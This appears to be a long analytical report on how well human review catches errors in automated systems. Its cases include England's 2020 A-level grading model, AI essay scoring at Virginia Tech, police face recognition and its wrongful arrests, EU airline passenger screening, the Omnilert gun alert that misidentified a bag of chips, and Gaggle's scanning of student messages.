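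The school's past results also limit its best student. Suppose her teachers proposed an A*, but none of the 24 earlier students achieved one and the exams at 16 gave no reason to predict better grades. With a weight of 0.3 on the teachers' grades, her proposed A* counts as 0.3 of an A* in the class of eight. This rounds to zero, so she does not get one.

These grades were still provisional. Exam boards placed every student on a national scale of marks and set the grade boundaries so that each subject's results came close to a national prediction. This could move a student near a boundary up or down a grade.

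The rule for small classes was statistically sensible, but it made teachers' grades count for more in some subjects than in others. Only 2% of schools had German classes large enough that the model did not use teachers' grades, compared with 71% for mathematics. The share of students who got an A or A* rose from 2019 by 13.3 percentage points in German and 0.8 points in mathematics. Based on 2019 figures, about four-fifths of all A-level entries were in classes above the upper limit.

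### Were the grades solely automated?

Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1% of the 718,276 grades, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more. The share of students with at least one lowered grade was probably higher than 39%, since most take three subjects. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of the results were within one grade of the teachers' estimate, but a one-grade drop is often enough to lose a student a university place.

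In its privacy impact statement, Ofqual (2020) argued that Article 22 did not apply because people had taken part at two points. Teachers had decided the estimated grades and rankings, and the model never changed a ranking. Exam board officers then reviewed the results, investigated anything that seemed anomalous, and could refuse to sign them off.

The model could not have produced anyone's grade without the teachers' ranking, so by Baum and Laux's causal test the teachers were in the loop. But they ranked the students before the model ran and could not change its output. The model set the number of Bs at the school, and the ranking determined which students got them. The eighth student's teachers could have been right both to rank her last and to judge that she deserved a C.

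The exam boards' officers checked results at the right time and with some authority, but they lacked the information they needed. They examined results by subject and, where appropriate, by school, but Ofqual acknowledges in its technical account that they did not have any student's work. They could therefore notice that a school's results looked odd but could not judge whether a particular student deserved a better grade. Schools could appeal afterwards if they believed someone had applied the model incorrectly, but this would not have helped a student whose grade had been calculated exactly as Ofqual intended.

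Ofqual also described its position inconsistently. The ICO said Ofqual had told it that no automated decision-making took place when the model was applied. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) noted that this seemed to contradict the privacy statement, which said the process had both automated and human elements. The privacy statement is easier to defend because it leaves room to argue about whether the process was solely automated. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-level controversy* treated the grades as the product of an algorithm.

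Whether a grading decision was solely automated probably depends on the size of the class. Where n, the measure of class size, was below 5, a teacher decided the grade. In a large class, nobody with the power to change a student's grade had considered that student's work, so the decision looks solely automated in substance, despite the human effort that preceded it. The answer is unclear for classes in between.

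No court settled the question. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old student, threatened to challenge the model on several grounds, including the rules on automated decisions, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020). His lawyers wrote to Ofqual on 14 August. Three days later the government and Ofqual gave way, and every student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The government acknowledged "significant inconsistencies" in the model's results, according to the ICO. In a similar dispute, Norway's regulator had already issued a draft order on 8 August for the International Baccalaureate, which runs school programmes around the world, to redo its final grades, according to O'Hare and Amparbeng's *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*.

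The reversal raised the grades of students like the one in eighth place, but universities had already spent four days admitting students on the lower grades. It also brought back the generous and uneven grading that Ofqual had tried to prevent. In the teachers' estimates, 37.7% of grades were A or A*, compared with 27.6% under the model. Students with generous teachers now had better grades than equally able students with strict teachers, who gained little from the change.

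England's case mainly shows the harm of having no review. The model limited students' grades based on their school's previous results, and it passed on any mistake in a teacher's ranking. It didn't imitate prejudiced examiners, and Ofqual's own analysis found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against particular social groups. A real review would have let a student ask an examiner to look at her coursework and mock exams before universities acted on the grade. Reviewing hundreds of thousands of reductions would have been a huge task in August 2020, but the exam boards could have started with the 25,000 reductions of two grades or more.

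### One human and one AI reader at Virginia Tech

At Virginia Tech, a person and a large language model each score every essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points out of 12. The limit was four points when both first readers were human. According to Virginia Tech, a university research team led by Louis Hickman, a psychologist who studies machine learning in the workplace, spent three years creating and testing the approach.

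Suppose an essay deserves a 9, but a tired human reader gives it a 6 while the AI gives it a 9. Because the scores differ by three points, a second person reads the essay and can correct the score. Under the old rule, if two human readers had given it a 6 and a 9, nobody else would have read it, so the new system is better at catching this kind of mistake.

Now suppose the essay is plainly written but thoughtful, and both readers prefer a more polished style. The human gives it a 6 and the AI gives it a 7. The gap is only one point, so the essay keeps a score well below the 9 it deserves. The reason is easy to see in symbols. Let t be the score the essay deserves, b the error that both readers share, and u and v the errors that each makes separately. The human's score is t + b + u and the AI's is t + b + v. The gap between them is

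(t + b + u) − (t + b + v) = u − v.

The shared error disappears from the calculation, however large it is. The rule detects disagreement, and disagreement is only a partial guide to error.

Two human readers can also share a bias, so the old system had the same weakness. The risk may be greater with the AI model because the university trained it on past essays. If it learned from earlier readers' scores, it would tend to reproduce any bias those readers shared, as the program at St George's did. If the model's scores correlated with its readers' scores as closely as those of Franglen's program did with the panel's, the two would seldom differ by enough to bring in anyone else.

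The lower threshold is therefore not necessarily stricter. Suppose the differences between two human readers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. About 5% of essays would then exceed the old limit of four points. If the AI differed from people by the same amount, about 32% would exceed the new limit of two. Each essay would need roughly 1.3 human readings instead of 2.05, and more disagreements would be resolved. But if the AI matched human scores more closely, with a standard deviation of one point, only 5% of essays would reach a second person. Closer agreement would look like a success, but it would also mean that one human reader and a program trained to resemble human readers had determined the essay score for 95% of applicants.

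Virginia Tech says it tested the model for accuracy and fairness and will keep evaluating the outcomes. It would be useful for the university to publish the share of essays that go to a second person. It could also give second readers a random sample of essays on which the human and the AI agreed, without showing them the scores, which would reveal individual lapses that the rule misses. Detecting a bias common to all the readers would require a different test, such as Collier's, in which researchers change a detail that should not matter and check whether the score changes.

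### When the score comes before the reading

Virginia Tech uses an AI score to check a person's judgement of the same essay. Elsewhere, software gives staff information that can influence a judgement they have yet to make. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew criticism in 2025 after its student newspaper, the *Daily Tar Heel*, reported that it was using AI to assess the writing in applicants' essays. The university says that trained people evaluate every application and that the software only gives them data on essays and school transcripts. This meets the requirement for a human decision, but whether staff also read the essays independently depends on when they see the scores. A reader who already knows that an essay scored badly for style may notice its clumsy sentences before its ideas.

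The University of Texas used a program called GRADE for PhD admissions until 2020, and staff gave files with very low scores only a quick check. GRADE had learned from previous committees' decisions, so it would tend to give a low score to an applicant whom those committees would have undervalued. The low score then left a professor less time to notice that it was wrong.

Applicants to Texas were still better protected than those at St George's, because a person opened every file and could ask for a full review. The department could have tested this protection by mixing some low-scoring files into the full-review pile with the scores removed. If professors had admitted hardly any of those applicants, that would have suggested the quick check was adequate, unless the professors shared the bias of the committees whose decisions had trained the program.

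## Face recognition and passenger screening

Police use face recognition to scan passers-by for people on a watchlist, and to identify someone in a picture they already have, such as a still from a shop's security camera. A person should check the result in both cases. An officer beside a live camera can ask the flagged person for a name, but a detective with a database match may have only two photographs to compare, and the matched person may not know about the match until the arrest. Airlines' booking records go through similar automated matching and human checks.

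### From a passing face to a stop

Police in Western Australia ran a trial of live cameras between June and October 2026. The process had five steps, according to the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*:

1. A superintendent or more senior officer approved the location and the kinds of people on the watchlist.
2. Software compared each passing face with the watchlist. It raised an alert if the similarity score reached the threshold, and otherwise pixelated the face on the operator's screen.
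3. An officer compared the two pictures behind each alert, taking account of the score and of technical and environmental conditions.
4. If the match looked plausible, an officer could speak to the person to confirm who they were.
5. Officers decided what to do next. An alert alone did not justify an arrest.

Officers check an alert twice, with different information each time. At the screen they have the same two pictures as the software, so they can make the same mistake when a stranger closely resembles the wanted person. In the street they can ask for a name, look at a driving licence or notice that the person is far too tall. The street check is more likely to expose an error, but it means stopping someone who may have done nothing. The AI Act's two-person rule would add another reviewer at the screen, but neither reviewer would have new information.

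In the *Bridges* case, an English court faulted the police for giving individual officers too much discretion in choosing whom to look for.

### Searching a photo database

A database search starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, called a probe image. The New York City Police Department compares it with arrest and parole photographs, according to its *Facial Recognition* (2026). The software makes a numerical template of the probe, scores it against the photographs and lists the most similar ones. An analyst then looks through the list for a possible match.

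*Biometrics* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, explains that the department's rules also require a colleague to examine the match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. Even an approved match is only a lead, so detectives need other evidence to establish probable cause, the reasonable grounds for suspicion that American law requires for an arrest.

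The ranking always has somebody at the top, even if nobody in the database is a good match. If the culprit has never had an arrest photograph taken in New York, every candidate on the list is the wrong person, and the list may not show this. Suppose police run 100 searches, the database contains the culprit in half of them, and the software ranks the culprit first in 90% of that half. The top candidate will be right in 45 searches and wrong in 55.

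A minimum score removes the weakest candidates, but a large database contains many lookalikes. The National Physical Laboratory reported one false alert per 6,000 passers-by with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, or one false match per 60 million comparisons. With the same software, threshold and picture quality, a search of 10 million photographs for someone who wasn't among them would produce at least one false match about 15% of the time. The results would probably be worse with a grainy picture from a shop's ceiling camera.

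Checking the match is also harder than it seems. Two strangers picked at random seldom look alike, but software that has searched millions of photographs returns the stranger who looks most like the suspect. Because the search selects for resemblance, a strong resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if police had found the same person by other means.

### One right alert in twelve

Most alerts from a live camera can be false when few of the people passing it are on the watchlist. Suppose a million people walk past, 10 of whom are listed, and the software recognises 90% of listed people and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 others. It will correctly flag nine people and wrongly flag about 100, so only about one alert in twelve will be right.

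The software in this example is wrong about very few of the people it scans. Most of its alerts are still false because almost everyone who walks past is someone the police are not looking for. With N people passing, W of them wanted, a hit rate h and a false alert rate f, the share of alerts that are right is

hW / (hW + f(N − W)).

If 1,000 of the million were wanted instead of 10, the same software would produce 900 true alerts and still about 100 false ones, so nine alerts in ten would be right. To judge how far to trust an alert, an officer therefore needs to know roughly what share of the people scanned are wanted, as well as how accurate the software is. Alerts from the same camera may deserve more trust outside a court where many people have outstanding warrants than at a village fair.

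A good reviewer at the screen reduces the number of mistaken stops but doesn't eliminate them. If officers dismissed 80 of the 100 false alerts and kept all nine true ones, they would stop 29 people, 20 of them by mistake. Dismissing alerts more readily would spare some of those 20, but officers would probably also start to let wanted people go.

### What police cameras have found

Western Australia's cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, nine of them wrong. The police divided those nine errors by all the faces scanned to get an error rate of 0.00065%. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). As a share of alerts, the error rate was 3.1%.

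The trial did much better than the example above, partly because it produced only one false alert per 153,000 faces. At that rate, the example's million faces would still produce six or seven false alerts alongside nine true ones, so about two in five alerts would be wrong. The trial also had far more people to find, with about 205 correct alerts per million faces. Police identified 146 registered sex offenders, about half as many as there were correct alerts, and arrested 122 people. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* puts the watchlist at 4,000 photographs. Adding people whom officers are likely to meet can raise the share of correct alerts even if the software doesn't improve.

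Location has a similar effect. Three operations at the Perth Royal Show scanned 223,749 faces and produced 15 alerts, a rate less than a third of that for the whole trial. If false alerts were as common there as elsewhere, one or two of the 15 would have been false, or roughly one in ten. The police have not said how many were false.

None of the nine false alerts led to an arrest. Each one did lead to an interaction with the person, the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said, according to Bot Mutiny. This suggests that officers caught none of the errors at the screen and discovered all nine only by approaching people, though the force may have left out alerts that officers had dismissed at the screen. In London, officers caught some errors at the screen, leaving four of 10 wrongly flagged people alone.

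London's figures used to be much worse. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of the Metropolitan Police's trials for an independent report published in 2019. Of the 42 matches they could assess, officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) contrasts this result with the Australian figures.

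Officers in those trials did scrutinize the matches, rejecting more than a third of them, but their review was not very accurate. If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, officers caught 16 of at least 30 errors, or 53% at most. The share would be lower if some of the rejected people were on the watchlist.

By 2025 the Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. The BBC reported that the force planned more deployments each week. The force's Croydon pilot used cameras on lampposts and buildings, and officers made an arrest every 35 minutes over 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. An arrest rate measures how productive the cameras made police time, but it doesn't show how many people officers stopped by mistake.

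Essex Police had one wrong alert in 61, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers*. The force used different software from London's and watchlists with 1,322 identities in total.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Known false alerts | False alerts as a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2019 study | Not comparable | 42 | 14, plus up to 16 that officers rejected | At least 33% |
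| London, 2025 | Over 3 million | Not comparable | 10 | About 0.6% |
| Western Australia, 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 3.1% |
| Essex, 2023 to 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 1.6% |

The London percentage for 2025 covers a slightly different period from the count of 10. Only the 2019 figures come from independent researchers, while police forces counted their own errors in the other rows. Even so, a fall from at least a third of alerts to a few in a hundred or fewer is too large to be explained by differences in counting. Higher thresholds may explain part of the fall, but they also lead to more missed matches. Western Australia's results do not include an estimate of how many listed people walked past without an alert.

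Small trials can also make a system look more accurate than it has been shown to be. Immigration Enforcement's cameras at the Welsh port of Holyhead scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025 and raised no false alerts, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. This is good evidence that the system met its target of no more than one false alert per 1,000 faces. But a system with a true rate of one per 10,000 would also raise no false alerts in a trial of that size nearly half the time.

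An average may hide large differences between groups. CaraComp mentions research in which false match rates differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes 100. If one group makes up a tenth of passers-by and has ten times the false alert rate of everyone else, it will account for more than half of the false alerts. Western Australia's police reply that tests of their software found little variation between groups in controlled conditions. That is reassuring, but a force would need data on many more than nine errors to find out whether the same is true in the street.

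### Airline passengers

EU law requires a person to review every match that software finds when screening airline passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking records to each country's passenger information unit. The records include names, routes, contact details and payment methods. The unit's software compares them with police databases. It can also apply criteria staff set in advance, such as an unusual route combined with a late cash booking.

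Article 6 of the directive requires staff to review each match individually "by non-automated means" before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Even after that review, Article 7 forbids the authority to rely only on the automated result for a decision that significantly harms a passenger.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the system, and the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case (C-817/19) in June 2022. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. Member states must give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers must also check that the match is not discriminatory. If they find no reasonable basis for suspicion, they must not pass the match on.

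The units must document each review so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the human review and the software produce different results, the authorities must prefer the human result. These conditions go further than most rules on meaningful involvement, which describe the reviewer's powers but not the question the reviewer must answer.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement, partly because reviewers might be unable to discover why such a system had flagged someone. That would make the review pointless. If a reviewer can see that the software flagged a passenger for sharing a name with a suspect, they can compare the two dates of birth, but a high risk score alone gives them nothing in particular to check. The same reasoning would count against many admissions scores, although the ruling doesn't cover them.

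According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019. After human review, the passenger information units passed on 0.11% of passengers, fewer than one in five of those flagged. The Court of Justice of the EU found that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were incorrect matches.

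A rejection rate that high is strong evidence that reviewers were really checking the matches. It is weaker evidence that they checked them well, because the figures don't show how many of the people they cleared should have been passed on, or how many of the 1,100 had done anything wrong. The task is also easier than comparing faces. Booking records are often incomplete, so many false matches presumably involve two people with the same name, and a passport number can settle those. Reviewers usually have some time, since airlines first send the data one or two days before departure.

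The remaining burden on passengers depends on what the authorities do next. A discreet passport check is a minor inconvenience, but a few hours of questioning could make someone miss a connecting flight. The directive's human review reduces the number of people exposed to that risk by about four-fifths, a larger effect than anyone has demonstrated for the screen check in live face recognition.

### Six months in jail after a match

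The worst known outcomes come from database searches, even though analysts and detectives usually have far more time to think than an officer beside a camera. A woman from Tennessee spent about six months in jail after North Dakota police matched her face to a suspect's. Her lawsuit alleges that the police treated the match as probable cause without corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

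According to news reports, a Fargo police detective investigating bank fraud compared the suspect with a woman's driving licence and social media photographs and concluded that she was the suspect. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had been more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

Somebody reviewed the match by comparing more pictures of the woman with the suspect, but the software had already picked her out for her resemblance to the suspect. That check could have exposed a poor match, but it was much less likely to expose a good lookalike. The law required probable cause, and if the complaint is right, the police failed to look for evidence that didn't depend on her face. Any one of the bank records, a phone's location or a conversation with her before the arrest could have revealed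 the mistake.

The length of her detention was a separate failure. The wrong match led police to suspect her, but it does not explain why it took months for anyone to examine her alibi. A prompt review after she was detained could still have spared her most of the six months in custody.

### The Jacksonville arrests

Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, suspected a man named Dillon of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, the main evidence against this alibi was a face recognition match. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union brought against the police department and others. The complaint accuses the police of letting software "stand in for an investigation".

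Police used the match to start the inquiry and then to discount an alibi that could have shown the match was wrong. An alibi that places someone 300 miles away is easy to test with phone records, card payments or witnesses, and if true, it would almost certainly rule out their presence at the restaurant. It would have been sensible to test the alibi first and treat the match as doubtful until then.

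His arrest was one of several wrongful arrests in the area. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) attributes them to police treating possible matches from a search as probable cause. The usual rule is to treat such matches as leads that require independent investigation, and on this account the rule was sound but the police did not follow it. CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States in recent years.

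More accurate software would give these departments fewer wrong candidates, but it would also make detectives more confident in each candidate. Unless detectives looked for other evidence, the remaining mistakes could be harder to undo.

### New York's missing approvals

New York City's rules went into more detail than a general warning about leads. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, asked the police department's inspector general to investigate whether officers were breaking those rules. Its letter, *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025), also led to the publication of a case that shows how a match can appear better supported than it is.

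Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition in a public lewdness case, although he was 6 feet 2 inches tall and they were looking for a man of 5 feet 6 inches. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that police held him for two days. His lawyer said the prosecution continued even after the defence presented evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

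Besides the facial recognition match, the police had a witness who had picked Williams's photograph from an array, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025). A police spokesperson told the newspaper that officers "cannot and will never make an arrest solely using" the technology, and the witness's identification formally satisfied that rule.

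But the witness's choice was not independent of the software. If software selects the man who looks most like the culprit and police put his photograph beside those of several others, an honest witness is likely to choose him. The software and the witness can then be wrong for the same reason, much as the human and AI essay readers at Virginia Tech can both prefer polished prose. Police needed evidence that could distinguish the culprit from a lookalike, such as the eight-inch difference in height, which was available before they made an arrest.

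The inspector general's office, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published its audit on 17 November 2026. The Chief reports that the audit found the police largely complied with the city's surveillance transparency law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. According to CaraComp, about a third of searches by the police department's Intelligence Division lacked the supervisor's review that the policy required.

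The number of searches affected is less certain than the share. The department ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, and CaraComp estimates that a third of them, 8,700, went unreviewed. That estimate would be right only if the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to that division, but its article attributes them to the Facial Identification Section.

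Even when a supervisor's approval is missing, an analyst may have examined the match carefully, and the match may have been correct. But the department lost a chance to catch the analyst's mistakes, and without the records it can't easily establish how often such mistakes occurred. By Baum and Laux's test, the supervisor was not in the loop for those searches. The department could make the software withhold a match until a supervisor records a decision. This would end the missing approvals, but a busy supervisor might then approve everything.

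In some of the searches, investigators reportedly used publicly available photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect, which broke the department's policy. If a detective thinks a thief resembles an actor and searches with the actor's photograph, the software will look for people who resemble the actor. A reviewer could correctly confirm a close match between the two pictures and still be no nearer to finding the thief. It would have been more useful to check where the probe image came from before running the search.

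The audit made 17 recommendations. Legal Aid has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, which is few compared with 26,000 searches in one year. But not every search leads to an arrest, and the seven are only the cases that came to light and reached Legal Aid. To calculate a fair error rate, the department would have to follow a sample of matches through to the end of each case.

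Detroit offers some idea of what tighter rules do. Its settlement of a wrongful arrest case limits the use of matches to build photo line-ups, and police ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three of the nine concerned murders. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest a lookalike, but also fewer leads in crimes with no other suspect. It is hard to know whether Detroit gave up many good leads, because nobody runs the searches that the new rules discourage.

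## Alerts about weapons, threats and cheating

Weapon detectors, message scanners and exam monitors flag objects or behaviour rather than known people. An officer who doubts a face match can ask for a driving licence, but reviewers of these alerts have no such document to check. They must judge what a picture or a sentence means, such as whether a dark shape in a teenager's hand is a gun, sometimes within seconds. Guns are also far rarer in schools than phones and snacks, so, as with live face recognition, most alerts can be false even if the software seldom makes mistakes.

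### From the camera to the patrol car

Baltimore County, Maryland, has used the weapon detection software Omnilert in all its public schools since spring 2024. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) and Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describe the route an alert should take:

1. Software searches pictures from the schools' existing cameras for objects that resemble firearms.
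2. If the likelihood of a gun passes a threshold, the company's monitoring staff look at the picture and either drop the alert or forward it.
3. The school district's safety office reviews the alert, then validates or cancels it.
4. If the office validates the alert, it notifies the police, who send officers.
5. The officers find the person in the picture and decide what to do.

At several of these points, a mistake can go uncorrected or the correction can get lost. The company's reviewer checks the same picture the software analyzed and may make the same mistake. The safety office may cancel the alert, but principals and other staff also receive it, and one of them may miss the cancellation. If that person phones the police, the dispatcher hears about someone with a gun and may never learn that a computer raised the alarm. The officers get an even shorter version, without the picture that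 would let them doubt it.

### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, while he was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit that Matthews describes. The first human reviewers, Omnilert's monitoring team, repeated the software's error. A company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the team had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun, and had forwarded it within seconds.

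According to the official timeline, Omnilert issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. In a second review between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police department official who works with schools corrected the error by cancelling the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

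Eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, according to the complaint as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. They ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. One officer remarked, "It's the Omnilert," referring to the school's AI surveillance system.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why the principal had not known about the cancellation. The principal had opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal noticed the message only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

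The district says it sends alerts to school administrators only "for awareness purposes" and expects them to take concerns to the central safety office, so the principal was not supposed to decide anything. But the district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol, and corrected this later in the week. If the spokesperson could misunderstand the procedure after the event, a principal looking at an apparent gun on her phone could easily misunderstand it too. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person, but produced no attendance logs to confirm this.

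Three people with the right information and competence correctly judged the alert false within two minutes, so review was neither absent nor nominal. Their cancellation closed the alert in Omnilert but could not stop someone who still had the picture from calling the police. The principal's call came 11 minutes after the cancellation, so the emergency was not too fast for review. One of the three reviewers worked with the police department, so somebody there already knew the alert was false when the precinct sent officers.

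It is less clear whether the company's reviewers made a reasonable mistake. Omnilert's spokesperson said the object looked like a gun to most people, even those who knew it wasn't one. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. The district quickly cancelled the alert, which supports Allen's view, but its staff also had a short video, which may explain why they reached a different conclusion from the reviewers.

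The inspector general found no racial bias in the alert, reasoning that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees and doubts that the principal would have called the police about white students. The finding about the software is little evidence of whether bias affected the decisions of the principal and the police. Software can also make more errors about one group without using race as an input, as research on face recognition has found. A test for this would have to compare false alerts for people of different skin tones holding the same objects.

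### Getting a cancellation through

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts. Fifteen people had received this one, 10 of them in the police department. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and train twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. Nearby Charles County already sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told the Banner this was because "principals are not security experts". He said the county had had no false positives. He was presumably not counting alerts his team resolved without the police, since he also described contacting the parents of children playing with toy weapons.

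Sending alerts to fewer people removes one way a dismissed alert can reach the police, but a teacher could still see the picture over a colleague's shoulder and phone for help. The inspector general also warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

*Omnilert*, by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends that at that later stage the police dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that dispatchers confirm an alert is still active before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with AI. The dispatcher's check seems the most useful of all these measures, because it would have worked at Kenwood even though the principal had missed the message. The check would depend on the caller mentioning Omnilert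 or the dispatcher asking about it.

The students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for verification, cancellation and training.

### What gun detectors find and miss

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flags from the software would produce 400 alerts for the district and fewer than four calls to the police. The district budgets $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, about $5 per student.

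The lawsuit uses the last figure to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. Matthews explains that this goes too far because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A staff member who takes a realistic toy gun from a student has probably done something useful without involving the police. But the figures don't give the number of real guns.

Defenders of these systems can point to some real finds. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, cites a district whose system identified six real firearms. In Baltimore County, officials showed a councilman examples in which they said Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes. Finding six guns is valuable, but judging a system also requires knowing how many false alerts it raised and how many guns it missed.

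AI gun detection can miss a gun used in a shooting. In January 2025, Omnilert's system failed to detect the gun that a 17-year-old used to kill another student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. A district spokesperson blamed the position of the cameras, according to Gizmodo's *School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*. Better review could not have helped, because no alert reached a reviewer.

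### Scanning students' messages

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to search what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, violence or abuse. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that companies rarely publish false alarm rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from districts that kept their own records.

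Gaggle alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also flagged a photography class's pictures as possible nudity, and the principal's office called the students in. The system had already deleted the photographs from their school accounts, and the students could prove the alarm was false only because some had kept copies.

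Alert numbers differ widely between districts. In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in one year, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. In Polk County, Florida, which has over 100,000 students, the school safety programme received fewer than 500 alerts in four years. Differences between the students are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The software's settings may explain some of it, and Polk County's figure may cover only alerts serious enough to reach its safety programme.

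Lurye does not describe what Gaggle's human screeners did in any of these cases, and there is no published figure for them comparable to Omnilert's 96%. Whatever screening took place, most of the alerts that reached Lawrence still came to nothing. A company screener would be poorly placed to do much better because, unlike the teacher, they may not know that a violent paragraph was written for a horror story assignment.

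In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican" in a chat on her school account. When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it and, despite the context, police arrested her before the morning was over. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

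Her mother blames technology that picks out words regardless of context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blames the school, which he says should have treated the message as "a teachable moment". Both have a point, but a Tennessee law passed that year also required schools to report any threat of mass violence to law enforcement immediately. A member of staff who read the whole chat and recognised a joke might still have felt obliged to report it. The police and the court did not face the same time pressure and could have asked what the girl meant.

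Lurye describes two other cases in Florida. In one, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it, but Lightspeed had recorded it, and according to a student journalist "they were taken away like five minutes later". In the other, Snapchat's own software detected a girl's joke about school shootings, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested her at school within hours.

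School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That is plausible, since roughly 400 of the 1,200 alerts involved real issues. If even a few of those students were about to kill themselves, many people would think the alerts justified a large number of awkward conversations. A counsellor in Vancouver welcomes false alarms as a chance to meet students. The industry claims to have saved thousands of lives, but the Knight First Amendment Institute, citing the Associated Press, notes that no independent research has confirmed this.

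Seventy-two involuntary hospitalisations followed Polk County's alerts, with one alert in seven leading to a compulsory mental health examination. This may mean that the software found children in real danger, or that adults overreacted. Knowing what the examining doctors concluded would help to distinguish between these explanations. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, says a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic.

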